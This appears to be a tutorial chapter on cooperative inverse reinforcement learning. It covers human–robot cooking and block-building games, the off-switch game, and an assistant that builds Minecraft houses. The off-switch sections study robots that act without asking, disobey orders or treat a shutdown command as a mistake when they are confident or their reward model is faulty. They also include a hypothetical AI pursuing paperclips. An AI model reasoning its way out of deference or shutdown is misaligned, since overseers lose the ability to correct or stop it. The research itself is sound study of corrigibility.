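In those comparisons, the robot had an accurate model of the human. Malik and colleagues also tested mismatched pairs, using four kinds of simulated human and robots trained to expect each kind. With three ingredients and four recipes, they made the right meal this often:

| Actual human | Robot expects perfect teacher | Robot expects noisy teacher | Robot expects perfect expert | Robot expects noisy expert |
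|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect teacher | 100% | 100% | 100% | 75% |
| Noisy teacher | 96% | 97% | 97% | 75% |
| Perfect expert | 74% | 69% | 70% | 67% |
| Noisy expert | 36% | 41% | 38% | 48% |

A "teacher" follows the CIRL solution, an "expert" cooks as if alone, and the noisy versions of both are Boltzmann-rational. The human's behaviour affected the success rate much more than the robot's expectations did. Teachers succeeded more than 90 percent of the time on average, even when they made mistakes, compared with 70 percent for perfect experts and 41 percent for noisy ones.

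A robot trained to expect a perfect expert did just as well with a teacher as the robots that expected to be taught, so almost all of CIRL's advantage in this game came from the human's choice of ingredients. The robot's interpretation can be decisive, as in the salad example, but it may not be in every game. A further test added other kinds of error and a habit of waiting too often, and teaching again led to more correct meals.

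### What the cooks must agree on first

The coordinator is only a device for calculation. Nobody gives instructions during the game, so the players have to agree on their policies beforehand.

Like the paperclip game, the sandwich and soup game has more than one possible agreement. Under the robot's plan in the table above, bread means "sandwich". The robot could also treat bread as a sign of soup and respond with tomatoes. If the human knew this, she could start with bread when she wanted soup and wait when she wanted a sandwich, and both meals would always come out right. But if she starts a sandwich with bread while the robot is following this second plan, it ruins the sandwich by adding tomatoes.

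Making tomatoes for soup and waiting for a sandwich works with either plan. This fits Malik and colleagues' explanation that the human waits because making an ingredient is more likely to confuse the robot. Fisac and colleagues expect people to settle on whichever convention seems most natural.

The modified update lets the human make mistakes, but she and the robot still have to coordinate. Her Q-values depend on the robot's plan, so she has to know, at least roughly, how it will respond. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* treats coordination and computation as separate problems, and shows that in repeated games with a changing θ, the computation remains hard even if one planner chooses both policies.

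In a pilot study, Malik and colleagues told people part of this agreement. Twelve participants cooked on a screen with two robots, one trained with CIRL and the other with IRL. The experimenters called the first a "student" that expected to be taught and the second an "observer" that would learn by watching. Each participant cooked with each robot four times, once each with two, three, four and five recipes. There were two rounds, and the participant saw the robot's move before choosing her own.

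Across all the games, the CIRL robot's advantage was small and could have been due to chance (p = 0.08). With two, three or four recipes the robots performed about equally, but with five the CIRL robot did significantly better. Ten of the twelve participants preferred it, and nine found it easier to work with, though the names may have influenced these opinions.

Many participants said they behaved much the same way with both robots. One said she picked ingredients to rule out the wrong recipes as quickly as possible. If so, the same teaching worked better with a robot that expected it, unlike in the simulations with mismatched pairs. But the result with five recipes comes from only 12 meals per robot, and ten of the participants had a technical background. Malik and colleagues also warn that two rounds may have made teaching unusually easy.

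## Building with blocks: whether the human demonstrates or teaches

In the cooking simulations, success depended mainly on whether the human chose her ingredients to inform the robot. A robot that meets a new person doesn't know whether she will do this, so its designer has to decide how it should interpret her actions. In *Corrigible Assistance in One Round*, Lazarski and Fisac study this decision with a small building task.

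A human and a robot take turns adding blocks to a structure of four. The human wants shape A or shape B, and doesn't mind where it stands or which way it faces. She places the first block, which reveals nothing because both shapes start the same way, and the robot puts the second on top of it. Each player then has one block left, to place at the side or on top, and the human goes first. Shape A needs both blocks at the side, while shape B needs one at the side and one on top. A correct block earns 1 and an incorrect one costs 1, which gives these totals:

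| Human's block, then robot's | Total if she wants A | Total if she wants B |
|---|---|---|
| Side, side | 2 | 0 |
| Side, top | 0 | 2 |
| Top, side | 0 | 2 |
| Top, top | −2 | 0 |

### A limit on what the literal robot can infer

Let b be the robot's prior probability that she wants A. Suppose b is 0.2, perhaps because she built B four of the last five times.

A literal robot assumes that she builds as if she were alone. In that case, she would always place her block at the side for A. For B, the side and the top are equally good, so she would choose each half the time. If the robot sees her place a block at the side, Bayes' rule gives

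belief in A = (b × 1) / (b × 1 + (1 − b) × ½) = 2b/(1 + b)

With b = 0.2, this is 0.33. The robot expects to earn 0.67 by placing its own block at the side and 1.33 by placing it on top, so it chooses the top and completes B. If she places her block on top instead, the robot concludes that she wants B, adds a block at the side and again completes B. If she wants A, she can't get it built. Lazarski and Fisac call the robot incorrigible in this situation because she can't correct its mistake in the time available.

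The robot would place its block at the side if its belief in A were above 1/2, and 2b/(1 + b) is above 1/2 only when b is above 1/3.

Assuming that she is more rational doesn't help. With λ = 1, the robot's belief in A after a side placement is 0.31, and it rises toward a limit of 0.33 as λ grows. In the workshop, a higher λ made the robot more certain because the two goals called for different actions. Here, a perfectly rational builder might place a block at the side for either shape.

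More generally, suppose k moves are equally good for A and m for B, and she makes one that is good for both. The literal robot's belief in A then can't exceed mb/(mb + k(1 − b)). If k = m, the robot learns nothing from the move.

### Four levels of reasoning

Lazarski and Fisac's alternative is a robot that works through a short chain of imagined players, each responding to the one before:

- H0 is a human who builds as if alone.
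- R1 is a literal robot, which interprets her actions as those of H0.
- H2 is a human who teaches. She predicts how R1 will respond to each of her moves and chooses accordingly.
- R3 is a pragmatic robot, which interprets her actions as those of H2.

Only R3 actually acts. It imagines an R1 that follows the Boltzmann rule, so R1 usually picks the better option but sometimes slips. With b = 0.2 and a reliability of 1 for R1, the teaching human faces these expected totals:

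| Human's block | R1's response | Expected total if she wants A | Expected total if she wants B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Side | Top 66%, side 34% | 0.68 | 1.32 |
| Top | Side 88%, top 12% | −0.24 | 1.76 |

She therefore places her block at the side if she wants A and on top if she wants B. If R1 never slipped, it would always finish B, and her move would not affect her total. Because R1 sometimes slips, a side placement gives her about a one-in-three chance of getting A, which a top placement would rule out. If she wants B, a top placement is safer because it removes R1's uncertainty.

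R3 expects this behaviour, so a side placement is now evidence for A. If R3 assumes her reliability is λ = 1, its belief in A is 0.31, no better than the literal robot's. That belief rises to 0.71 with λ = 5 and 0.95 with λ = 10, and approaches 1 as λ grows.

Once R3 assumes that its teacher is reliable, it places its block at the side whatever she does. This completes A if her block is at the side and B if it is on top, so she decides which shape they build. The literal robot with b = 0.2 adds whichever piece B still lacks, so they build B either way.

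### Why one round can be enough

The reasoning could continue with a human who responds to R3, a robot that responds to her, and so on. In this game, it can stop at R3 because the human and robot already earn 2 for either shape, as much as if the robot had known the goal from the start. Since no pair of policies can earn more, neither player can gain by changing policy.

Fisac and colleagues call such a pair a pragmatic-pedagogic equilibrium. They based the idea on a model of human teaching from cognitive science, in which a teacher picks examples that lead the learner to the right conclusion and the learner expects this. They changed the teacher's aim from the learner's understanding to the team's reward.

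Unlike the paperclip and cooking games, the blocks allow only one convention that always succeeds, because a block on top makes A impossible.

Lazarski and Fisac prove that one round is enough for what they call action-separable games, which meet two conditions:

- For every goal, the teaching human has at least one best move, and none of her best moves for one goal is also a best move for another.
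- Signalling costs nothing. After any of these moves, the team can still earn as much as if the robot had known the goal all along.

The paperclip game fails both conditions. It has infinitely many values of θ but only three demonstrations, and at θ = 0.49 the human gives up 0.02 of reward to teach. A third target shape would also break the first condition in the block game if the human still had only two moves. Lazarski and Fisac leave for future work the games in which one move fits several goals.

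The theorem also describes a limit in which both players become perfectly rational, but the human's rationality must increase much faster. If R1's reliability is 10 instead of 1, it errs so rarely that the better move is worth only about 0.0025 more to her than the other. When b is below 1/3, her reliability must grow exponentially with R1's for her signal to stay clear. Lazarski and Fisac's algorithm avoids this problem by keeping R1 moderately noisy and assuming that the human notices any difference, however small. Once the values for each known goal are available, it checks both conditions in time proportional to the product of the numbers of goals, human actions and robot actions.

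### Which wrong assumption costs more

Milli and Dragan (2019), in *Literal or Pedagogic Human?*, asked what happens when the robot is wrong about whether the human is teaching. They proved that interpreting a teacher literally is never worse than interpreting a non-teacher as a teacher. This holds in any game where the players share one reward, and the proof has three steps:

- With a teaching human, the pragmatic robot does at least as well as the literal one, because it is the best response to her.
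- With a literal robot, a teaching human does at least as well as one who acts alone, because she teaches in order to improve on acting alone.
- With a human who acts alone, the literal robot does at least as well as the pragmatic one, because it is the best response to her.

In the block game with b = 0.2 and players who don't make mistakes, each pair builds the right shape this often:

| Human | Literal robot | Pragmatic robot |
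|---|---|---|
| Teaches | 80% | 100% |
| Builds as if alone | 80% | 60% |

The pragmatic robot fails when a person who wants B happens to place their block at the side. The robot takes this as a signal for A and builds the wrong shape.

Which robot to use depends on how many people teach, so the ranking alone can't determine it. In this example, the pragmatic robot is better if more than half of people teach. If b is above 1/3, the choice of robot makes no difference, because the literal robot also places its block at the side every time.

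### How people show a task

In *Showing versus Doing*, Ho, Littman and colleagues (2016) tested whether people change their behaviour when someone will learn from it. They recruited 60 online participants for each of two experiments. In each experiment, some participants did a task for a bonus, while others showed it to a learner and earned a bonus that depended on how well the learner then performed.

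In the first experiment, participants moved across a grid to one of three possible goals. Arriving at a goal reveals which one it is, but people who were showing their goal still preferred routes that ruled out the others early. On three trials for each of two goals, they took such a route 1.82 times on average, compared with 1.05 for people who were only doing the task.

The second experiment used a grid with orange, purple and cyan tiles. Each colour was either safe or lost the player 2 points per step, which gives eight possible reward functions. White tiles were always safe, and reaching the goal earned 10 points. People doing the task took efficient routes, while people showing it walked through several safe colours, stayed on coloured tiles when white ones were available, and went back and forth between safe tiles. Those showing the task revisited tiles 1.38 times on average, compared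 with 0.10 in the other group. Both groups won about the same number of points despite the extra steps.

Ho and colleagues then gave the routes to a standard IRL algorithm that assumes the human is only doing the task. The algorithm recovered the rewards more accurately from showing than from doing, as in the earlier simulations.

### Both robots on the same demonstrations

Milli and Dragan used the data from the coloured-tile experiment to compare literal and pragmatic robots. Each robot guessed which of the eight reward functions a participant had been given. In the pragmatic robot's model, a teacher earns the ordinary reward plus a bonus for each increase in a literal robot's belief in the true reward function.

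As the theorem predicts, the pragmatic robot did significantly worse with people who were only doing the task than the literal robot did with people who were teaching. But even with people who were teaching, the literal robot did slightly better than the pragmatic one, though not significantly. The pragmatic robot did better with simulated teachers who followed the model exactly, so the problem was that real teachers differed from the model.

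Part of the explanation is that not everyone asked to teach did so the way the model predicts. The teaching model fit better for only 70.0 percent of the people showing the task, while the literal model fit better for 89.7 percent of those doing it. When Milli and Dragan simulated a group in which 70 percent taught, the pragmatic robot's accuracy fell by about ten percentage points, to 90 percent, and the literal robot's hardly changed. The pragmatic robot was still more accurate in the simulation, so real people must also have departed from the model in other ways.

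Milli and Dragan tried to improve the pragmatic robot with a model that mixed teaching with ordinary behaviour. The mixture predicted people's actions much better, but the robot's guesses were no more accurate. They show how this can happen with a small example in which one action occurs only with goal 1, another only with goal 2, and a third with both. The first two actions reveal the goal even if the model is wrong about how often people take them. A model can therefore predict actions well by getting these frequencies right and still mislead the robot about the third action, the only ambiguous one. In their example, the model that makes the observed actions four times as probable assigns a lower probability to the correct goals.

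### Accuracy or control

Lazarski and Fisac reply that a pragmatic robot gives people more control over the result, even if its model of them is inaccurate. They also argue that it is less overconfident than a literal robot, which may treat an action as evidence for the goal it already expected.

The block game supports the point about control. With b = 0.2, the literal robot fails everyone who wants A, and they can't prevent it. The pragmatic robot fails some people who want B, but they could have got B by placing their block on top. Someone who uses the robot repeatedly might discover this after one or two failures. Milli and Dragan measured how often a robot guesses correctly from the way people happen to behave, while Lazarski and Fisac ask what people could achieve if they knew how the robot responds.

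The evidence doesn't show which measure matters more in practice. Lazarski and Fisac calculated their results for two shapes and didn't test the robot on people. Milli and Dragan used data from participants who believed they were teaching another person and received no feedback that would have let them adapt. This evidence is a good reason to prefer the literal interpretation for a robot that meets each user only once, but it is less informative about a robot whose users can watch it respond and try again.

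### Making people easier to learn from

Milli and Dragan suggest helping people teach instead of making the robot's interpretation more sophisticated. Sun, Zhu and Howard (2025), in *Training People to Reward Robots*, tried this with novices who taught a robot a motor skill in only eight demonstrations. Guidance on how to choose the demonstrations improved the robot's learning by 89 percent. When the novices later taught skills they hadn't practised, the improvement was 70 percent.

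A robot can also tell people what it needs to know. *Robots That Know What to Ask* (2026) describes a user study in which a robot arm requests demonstrations in three ways: without explanation, after acting out what it has learned so far, or after saying which feature of the task it is unsure about. The study's hypothesis is that the spoken explanation leads to the most useful demonstrations.

In a teaching game, *Show or Tell?* (2020) found that language lost more effectiveness than demonstration when the teacher and learner perceived the situation differently. But demonstrations were less likely to convey fine distinctions.

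*Robots Influencing Humans to Reveal their Goals during Collaboration and Competition* (Ghose, Gitelson and colleagues, 2026) describes a robot that doesn't rely on the person to teach it. The robot looks several moves ahead and steers the shared task towards situations where different goals call for different actions, so that a person reveals her goal just by pursuing it. In a cooking task with up to 30 meals, it identified the person's goal earlier and more accurately than the comparison methods. This approach needs such a situation, and the block game doesn't offer one in time. The robot could have placed its first block at the side instead of on top, but according to Lazarski and Fisac, the same ambiguity would then arise in mirror image.

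## The off switch: what uncertainty about the reward does to deference

In the block game, an unlucky prior could leave a person unable to correct the literal robot's beliefs in time. People can usually switch a machine off instead. But a robot earns no further reward once it is off, so a robot with a fixed goal seems to have a reason to avoid being switched off. As Russell puts it, "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead." In *The Off-Switch Game*, Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) asked whether a robot unsure of its goal has the opposite incentive.

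### One decision with three options

Suppose a household robot has found a pile of old papers and could throw them away. Let U be the value to the owner of having them gone, which is negative if she wants to keep them. She knows U and the robot doesn't. The robot moves first and has three options:

- Act: it throws the papers away without asking, and both players earn U.
- Switch itself off: the papers stay where they are, and both earn 0.
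- Wait: it tells the owner what it proposes. She either allows it, for a reward of U, or switches the robot off, for a reward of 0.

This is a CIRL game in which each player makes one decision and θ is U. If the robot acts, the expected value is E[U], and if it switches itself off, the value is 0. A rational owner allows the action if U is positive and switches the robot off if U is negative, so waiting for the owner's decision is worth E[max(U, 0)].

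Since max(U, 0) is never less than U or 0, its average is never less than E[U] or 0. Waiting is therefore never worse than the other two options, whatever the robot believes about U. It is strictly better if the robot thinks U could be either positive or negative.

Suppose U is +10 with probability 0.6 and −10 with probability 0.4. Acting is worth 6 − 4 = 2. Waiting is worth 6, because the owner allows the action when U is +10 and prevents it when U is −10. The difference of 4 is the robot's incentive to defer.

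As in the corridor, planning for the average reward leaves out what the robot is about to learn. The average here is 2, so a robot that planned this way would throw the papers away without asking. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compare their result to the standard theorem of decision theory that free information never lowers the expected value of a decision.

The incentive to wait depends on the owner's choice being related to U. If lightning switched the robot off with probability 0.4 regardless of U, waiting would be worth 0.6 × 2 = 1.2, and the robot would do better to act immediately, for an expected value of 2.

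### When the owner makes mistakes

Now suppose the owner makes the wrong choice with probability ε. Waiting is worth

0.6 × (1 − ε) × 10 − 0.4 × ε × 10 = 6 − 10ε

This is more than the 2 from acting only while ε is below 0.4, which is also the probability that the robot would be wrong if it acted. When the possible gain and loss are the same size, the robot should defer only if the owner is less likely to be wrong than it is. With an owner who errs 10 percent of the time, the values are:

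| Robot's probability that U = +10 | Acting | Waiting | Robot defers if ε is below |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 2 | 5 | 0.4 |
| 0.8 | 6 | 7 | 0.2 |
| 0.9 | 8 | 8 | 0.1 |
| 0.99 | 9.8 | 8.9 | 0.01 |
| 1 | 10 | 9 | never |

In the last row, the robot is certain of U and has no incentive to defer. If the owner never erred, waiting and acting would be equally good, but any chance of a mistake makes acting better. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that the robot has no incentive to defer for any known value of U. If that value is negative, the robot switches itself off instead of asking. *On Corrigibility and Alignment in Multi Agent Games* (2025) uses a similar simplification of the game, in which one random draw determines which option is better and another determines whether the human chooses rationally.

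The size of the possible loss matters too. If the loss from a mistake were 100 instead of 10, a robot that is 99 percent sure the papers are rubbish should still ask its owner, as long as the owner errs less than about 9 percent of the time. Uncertainty that doesn't affect the decision gives the robot no reason to wait. For example, a robot that thinks U is either 10 or 4 would act in both cases.

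Hadfield-Menell and colleagues describe an extreme case of an unreliable human, a toddler riding alone to preschool in a self-driving car. It would be irresponsible to offer the child a big red off switch, because the car has good information about what it should do and the toddler doesn't.

Their main model of human error is the Boltzmann rule, under which the owner allows the action with probability 1/(1 + exp(−λU)). With λ = 0.3, she chooses wrongly about 5 percent of the time when U is +10 or −10, and 43 percent of the time when it is +1 or −1. Most of her mistakes are therefore about things that hardly matter. If the robot's belief about U is a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ, its incentive to wait is

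Δ = σ² × E[slope] − |μ| × P(correction)

The slope is the rate at which the probability that she allows the action rises with U. The first term is what the players gain because her choice depends on U. The second is what they would lose if corrections, which are decisions that go against the robot's best guess, came at random. With a perfectly rational owner and μ = 2, the incentive is about 3.1 when σ is 10, but less than 0.01 when σ is 1.

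*A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) extends the analysis to any belief and any pattern of human error, and finds that the robot's choice depends on only five statistics.

### The cost of asking and the cost of doubt

So far, we have assumed that asking the owner doesn't reduce the reward. *CIRL Corrigibility is Fragile* identifies this as one of three assumptions behind the result. The other two are that the human is rational and that the players play the game only once. A "corrigible" system cooperates with people who want to correct it or shut it down. If asking reduces the reward by c, waiting for a perfectly rational owner is worth 6 − c in the original example, and the robot asks only if c is below 4. A robot that is certain of U doesn't ask if c is positive, even if the owner is perfectly rational.

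Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025), in *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game*, reach the same conclusion in a model where the robot has to learn its belief from data. The human first compares several pairs of options, such as risotto with more or less butter, and tells the robot which she prefers in each pair. The robot estimates her utility function from these comparisons, then acts, does nothing or defers. In 1,000 simulations with 30 noisy comparisons each, a robot that kept only its single best estimate never deferred. This follows directly from the theory, because such a robot behaves as if it knew U. Robots that also tracked how uncertain the estimate was sometimes deferred, and how they approximated that uncertainty made little difference. Designers therefore can't make a robot defer to people just by giving it a good estimate of what they want.

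Designers could try to make the robot defer more by making it less certain than the evidence justifies. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues simulated this with a population of customers and a robot that received a noisy hint about each customer's preferences. The expected reward was highest when the robot's uncertainty matched the evidence. Extra uncertainty strengthened its incentive to defer but made it less useful, especially when it had many actions to choose from. A robot that defers still has to choose an action to propose, and if it ignores the evidence, it will often propose the wrong one.

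### Following orders over many rounds

*Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) studies deference over many rounds. The human orders an action in each round, as in the game from Hadfield-Menell's thesis. The paper compares a robot that learns θ from her orders with one that simply obeys.

A learning robot that has the right model and acts on its average estimate of θ gets at least as much expected reward as a robot that always obeys. It gets more unless the human is perfectly rational, in which case it follows every order. The extra reward can come only from disobeying some orders. As the robot learns θ, the share of orders it follows approaches the share that are best. If the human gives the best order 80 percent of the time, the robot eventually disobeys 20 percent of her orders.

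This is a good outcome if the robot's model is correct. Because the model may be wrong, Milli and colleagues recommend methods that make the robot more obedient at the start. One method is to ignore the prior and use the θ that makes the human's orders most probable. The robot then follows her first order as long as some θ would make the ordered action the best one. Its choices also stay the same if it misjudges how reliable she is, whereas the same error can mislead a robot that uses the prior.

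### A robot with nothing left to learn

If deference comes from uncertainty, it should disappear as the robot learns. Astral Codex Ten's *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) describes a dispute over this point between Eliezer Yudkowsky's Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) and Russell's Berkeley group, the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI). CHAI advocates assistance games, and MIRI responded with this objection, which it called the problem of fully updated deference.

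Suppose the owner of the papers errs 10 percent of the time, and the robot starts with a probability of 0.6 that the papers are rubbish. Waiting for the owner's decision is then worth 5, and throwing the papers away without asking is worth 2. Now suppose the robot can first examine the papers, with 95 percent accuracy. If they look like rubbish, the probability that they are rises to 0.966. Throwing them away is then worth 9.3 and waiting 8.7, so the robot throws them away without asking. If they look valuable, it switches itself off, also without asking.

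Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge this limit. In their game, the human's decision is the only source of information about U, and they note that a robot with another source might prefer to use it and then decide for itself. *The Veto Variable* (2026) lists the absence of another source as a third condition for deference, in addition to a well-calibrated robot and a sufficiently rational human.

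In the example, though, the owner benefits, because the robot earns an average of 5.5 if it examines the papers and then decides, compared with 5 if it leaves the decision to her. A robot that really has learned what someone wants can serve her better by acting on that knowledge than by following her error-prone instructions, and in that case MIRI's objection has little force.

But the robot can become just as confident when its model is wrong. In Astral Codex Ten's example, an AI plans to fill the universe with paperclips in humans' favourite colour, and is unsure only about the colour. It has a reason to consult people only until it knows the colour. If none of its candidate values of θ represents a person who doesn't want the paperclips, it can't learn from a person's objections that she doesn't want them.

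### When the reward model is wrong

An incomplete set of candidate rewards can make a robot ignore sensible orders. Suppose a heating robot can lower the temperature, raise it or leave it alone, and it considers only two candidates, that the owner wants the room warmer or that she wants it cooler. If she is comfortable and tells the robot to leave the temperature alone, neither candidate makes that the best action, so the robot treats the order as a mistake. Milli and colleagues give a numerical version of this case.

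In simulations, a robot that was missing some of the features the human cared about obeyed less than it should have, and sometimes earned less than a robot that always obeyed. A robot with irrelevant extra features obeyed more than it would have with the correct model, and still learned to improve on the human's orders. A designer who isn't sure what people care about should therefore err on the side of including too many features.

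They also proposed a test for missing features. The robot obeys the first ten orders and checks whether it would have followed each one if it had seen no others. If it would often have disobeyed, its model is probably wrong, and it keeps obeying. In the simulations, this reduced the harm from missing features and did not worsen the results when the model was complete.

Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, points out that the test relies on other parts of the model. Suppose the human always chooses the better of two actions, but the robot's software records both as the same action. The robot predicts her orders perfectly and passes the test, but then carries out the worse action every time.

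Carey's main example is a sign error. The parameter θ is 0 or 1 with equal probability. A safe action is always worth 1, and a risky one is worth 2 if θ = 0 and −50 if θ = 1. One robot in ten has a programming error that adds 52 instead of subtracting it when θ = 1, so it calculates that the risky action is worth 54 instead of −50. It therefore prefers the risky action whatever it learns about θ. In 5 percent of games, the robot has the error and θ is 1, which lowers the expected total by 2.5. The other games can't make up for this, because each is worth at most 2.

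Letting the human order a shutdown doesn't help. Under the faulty reward function, shutting down is never the best action, so the robot treats the order as a mistake. If programmers instead hard-code the robot to shut down when told to, the human can ask for the safe action and order a shutdown if the robot starts on the risky one. A correct robot then earns 1 and a faulty one earns 0, for an average of 0.9.

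Hard-coding one response doesn't correct the faulty reward function that guides the robot's other choices, so Carey also considered changing the reward for shutting down. If that reward is large, even robots with correct reward functions shut down and accomplish nothing. If it equals the reward the robot would otherwise have expected, a trivial gain or loss elsewhere in the task can determine whether the switch still works.

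The proofs by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues assume that the robot's belief about the reward is correct, so they don't cover these cases. *CIRL Corrigibility is Fragile* replies that every method can fail if someone implements it wrongly, but concedes that some are more fragile than others. Carey's argument is about this difference in fragility. People need an off switch most when something else has gone wrong, so it shouldn't depend on an error-free prior and reward function. Carey recommends a small shutdown module, simple enough for programmers to verify, that still works when the rest of the system is faulty.

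### When the robot knows something the human does not

The owner of the papers knew everything relevant to the decision. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) shows that when the human lacks some of that information, the best plan may require the robot to act without asking, even if the human is perfectly rational.

In their example, a human wants to delete some files. Her computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of an operating system, and only she knows which. An assistant has a piece of code that works on just one of the versions, and only the assistant knows which. All four combinations are equally likely. Running the code has these payoffs, and not running it is worth 0:

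| Her version | Legacy code (for 1.0) | Modern code (for 2.0) |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

If the assistant always asks, the human can't tell which code it has. Her best policy is to refuse on version 1.0 and agree on version 2.0, which earns 1 on average. If the assistant instead runs legacy code without asking and asks only about modern code, she makes the same choices, but the average rises to 1.75 because legacy code now also runs on version 1.0, where it earns 3.

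Under this plan, the human can also infer from the assistant's question that the code is modern. *A Contextual-Bandit Oversight Game with Two-Sided Informational Asymmetry* (2026) uses the same idea in a repeated game where both sides have private information. If the AI's decision to ask is a credible signal, the human takes it into account when choosing a correction.

If one player knows everything relevant that the other knows, that player can make the decision. In the original off-switch game, this player is the human. When each player knows something relevant that the other doesn't, giving the human more information can make the assistant defer less. Garber and colleagues show this in a variant with three versions of the operating system. When the human knows only the first digit of her version number, the best plan is for the assistant always to ask, which gives an average payoff of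 1. When she knows the full number, the best plan is to ask about only one of the two types of code, and the average payoff rises to 4/3.

Communication can also reduce deference if the assistant can send only a limited number of messages. But if it can tell the human everything it has observed, there is always an optimal plan in which it defers. In the first file example, it would only need to say whether the code is legacy or modern. The human could then approve only the two combinations that work, for an average of 2.

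In these examples, the human is better off when the assistant sometimes doesn't ask, if the payoffs include everything she cares about. Garber and colleagues warn that a payoff function can leave out some human preferences. They also leave open how often such cases arise in practice.

### Deference that doesn't depend on doubt

Some recent proposals give the robot a reason to defer even when it is certain of the goal. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) adapts Garber and colleagues' game and adds separate utilities for safety, including a penalty for any first move that permanently removes future options. As *The Oversight Game* (2025) explains, these utilities are strictly ranked, so the guarantee doesn't require the robot to be uncertain about human preferences. *The Oversight Game* doesn't rely on such uncertainty either, and its AI doesn't try to learn the human's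 reward function.

*Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) keeps the assistance game but treats the shutdown command as an emergency stop whose value doesn't depend on the task. In the example of the papers, the robot would then have a reason to stop on command even if it were certain the papers were rubbish.

An unconditional rule of this kind would also make the self-driving car obey the toddler. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) therefore defines the problem relative to a set of circumstances in which an agent should respect a shutdown request. It also drops an earlier requirement that the agent never cause such a request, because an agent whose actions would lead to catastrophe might reasonably encourage people to shut it down.

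## Building houses in Minecraft: CIRL with a very large set of goals

The cooking games had at most six recipes, so the robot could keep a separate probability for each. A robot helping someone build a house can't do this, because she could want any of an enormous number of designs. Laidlaw and colleagues trained an assistant for this task in Minecraft, a video game in which players build with cube-shaped blocks. The person can correct the assistant by breaking a block it put in the wrong place, rather than by stopping it as in the off-switch game. The assistant then has to work out what else she would want to change.

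### Lemons and plums

Researchers had already trained neural networks on much smaller games of this kind. In *Training an Interactive Helper*, Woodward, Finn and Hausman (2019) trained two programs together in a row of five cells, where objects of two kinds appeared at the ends. The pair gained 1 for each good object they collected and lost 1 for each bad one. Only one program was shown which kind was good, and each of its moves reduced the reward by 0.1. With a helper, it moved about 4 times per game instead of the 29 it needed without one, and the average reward rose from 5.99 to 9.29, out of a possible 10 or so. The informed program collected the first object if it was good. Otherwise it stayed still, and the helper inferred that the other kind was good.

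Woodward, Finn and Hausman (2019), in *Learning to Interactively Learn and Assist*, then replaced the informed program with people. Ten participants collected either lemons or plums on a 5-by-5 grid, in 20 games with a trained assistant and 20 without. They averaged 4.2 with the assistant and 3.8 alone. The programs that had trained with the assistants scored 4.6 with them. People scored lower than these programs because of misunderstandings. In 12 percent of people's games with the assistant, it collected only the wrong fruit. In the rest, people did as well as the programs.

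The assistants had learned to interpret their training partners, who didn't behave quite like people. In another of these experiments, the two programs tended to start by moving in the same direction, but that direction varied between training runs. The reverse code in the paperclip game is a similar convention, and is useless to a newcomer who doesn't know it. Laidlaw and colleagues instead start with a model of how people build, then train the assistant to help that model.

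### A house as the reward parameter

Their Minecraft Building Assistance Game has all the parts of a CIRL game:

| CIRL part | Minecraft game |
|---|---|
| States | A grid of 11 × 10 × 10 locations, each with one of ten block types (air counts as one), plus the players' positions and supplies |
| Actions | Do nothing, move in one of six directions, place a block or break a block, with over 20,000 possibilities for each player |
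| Transition function | The rules of the game, which are the same for every house |
| Reward parameter θ | The target house |
| Reward function | +1 for each correct block placed or broken, −1 for each incorrect one |
| Starting draw | A random house from a collection built by people |
| Discount factor | 0.95 in training |

The human sees the target house as a transparent blueprint over the building site, but the assistant doesn't see it. A house can fill up to 9 × 8 × 8 = 576 locations, and Laidlaw and colleagues put the number of possible goals at over 10⁴⁰⁰, which is too many for any computer to store a probability for each.

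The reward measures progress towards the target. If d(s, θ) is the smallest number of blocks that someone would have to place or break to turn the current grid into the target, the reward for a step is

R = d(s, θ) − d(s′, θ)

The formula in the paper has these two terms the other way round, which would reward mistakes, but the paper's text describes this version. Before discounting, the rewards in a game add up to the total reduction in d. Placing a wrong block gives a reward of −1 and breaking it later gives +1, so a mistake that someone corrects wastes only time. The reward doesn't penalize the human's effort. The assistant still saves her work, because two players build the house faster and discounting makes early progress worth more.

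If the assistant thinks a block is right with probability p, placing it has an expected immediate reward of p − (1 − p) = 2p − 1, which is positive only if p is above one half. Digging out the foundation, for example, passes this test early because it requires little knowledge of the house, while the final decorations require a lot. The helper in *MindZero* (2026) has a similar problem in a small grid world, where a human wants to put together two blocks of particular colours. It has to infer the goal early enough to be useful, but can lose a lot of time if it commits to the wrong one.

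### Why trial and error failed

Once the human's policy is fixed, the game is a POMDP, as in the corridor. Laidlaw and colleagues first tried to solve it with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a standard reinforcement learning method. PPO has a neural network play many games and repeatedly adjusts it to make actions followed by high rewards more likely. It has worked well in other games with hidden information.

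In Minecraft, the reward is too noisy for this. It depends on the human's blocks as well as the assistant's, and the assistant can influence hers only indirectly. Even a sensible guess about the house is sometimes wrong, so the same good decision might earn 1 point in one game and lose 1 in the next. PPO has to use these rewards to learn two skills at once, predicting the house and deciding what to build. Early in training, most of the assistant's blocks are wrong, so the clearest pattern in the rewards is that building loses points, and the assistant learns to build little or nothing.

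Laidlaw and colleagues tried to reduce the noise by rewarding the assistant only for its own blocks, and added a training signal for choosing the right block type. The best version still built only about 7 percent of the house. They also warn that the first change could be dangerous, because an assistant with a separate reward might gain by stopping the human from placing blocks so that it can place them itself. With a shared reward, it has no such incentive.

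The assistant's share fell from 7.2 to 2.8 percent when the best version of PPO also trained its network to predict the house. PPO doesn't use this prediction to plan ahead, which may be why it didn't help.

### Searching when the reward is hidden

AssistanceZero, the method that worked, learns to predict the house and uses that prediction to plan. It extends AlphaZero, a program that reached superhuman strength in chess and Go by combining a neural network with tree search.

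To simulate a sequence of moves, AlphaZero's search needs to know where each move leads and what reward it brings. In the Minecraft game, the next state also depends on what the human does, and the reward depends on θ. AssistanceZero predicts both. Its network reads the history of the game so far and produces four outputs:

- a probability for each action the assistant could take, which guides the search
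- an estimate of the reward still to come
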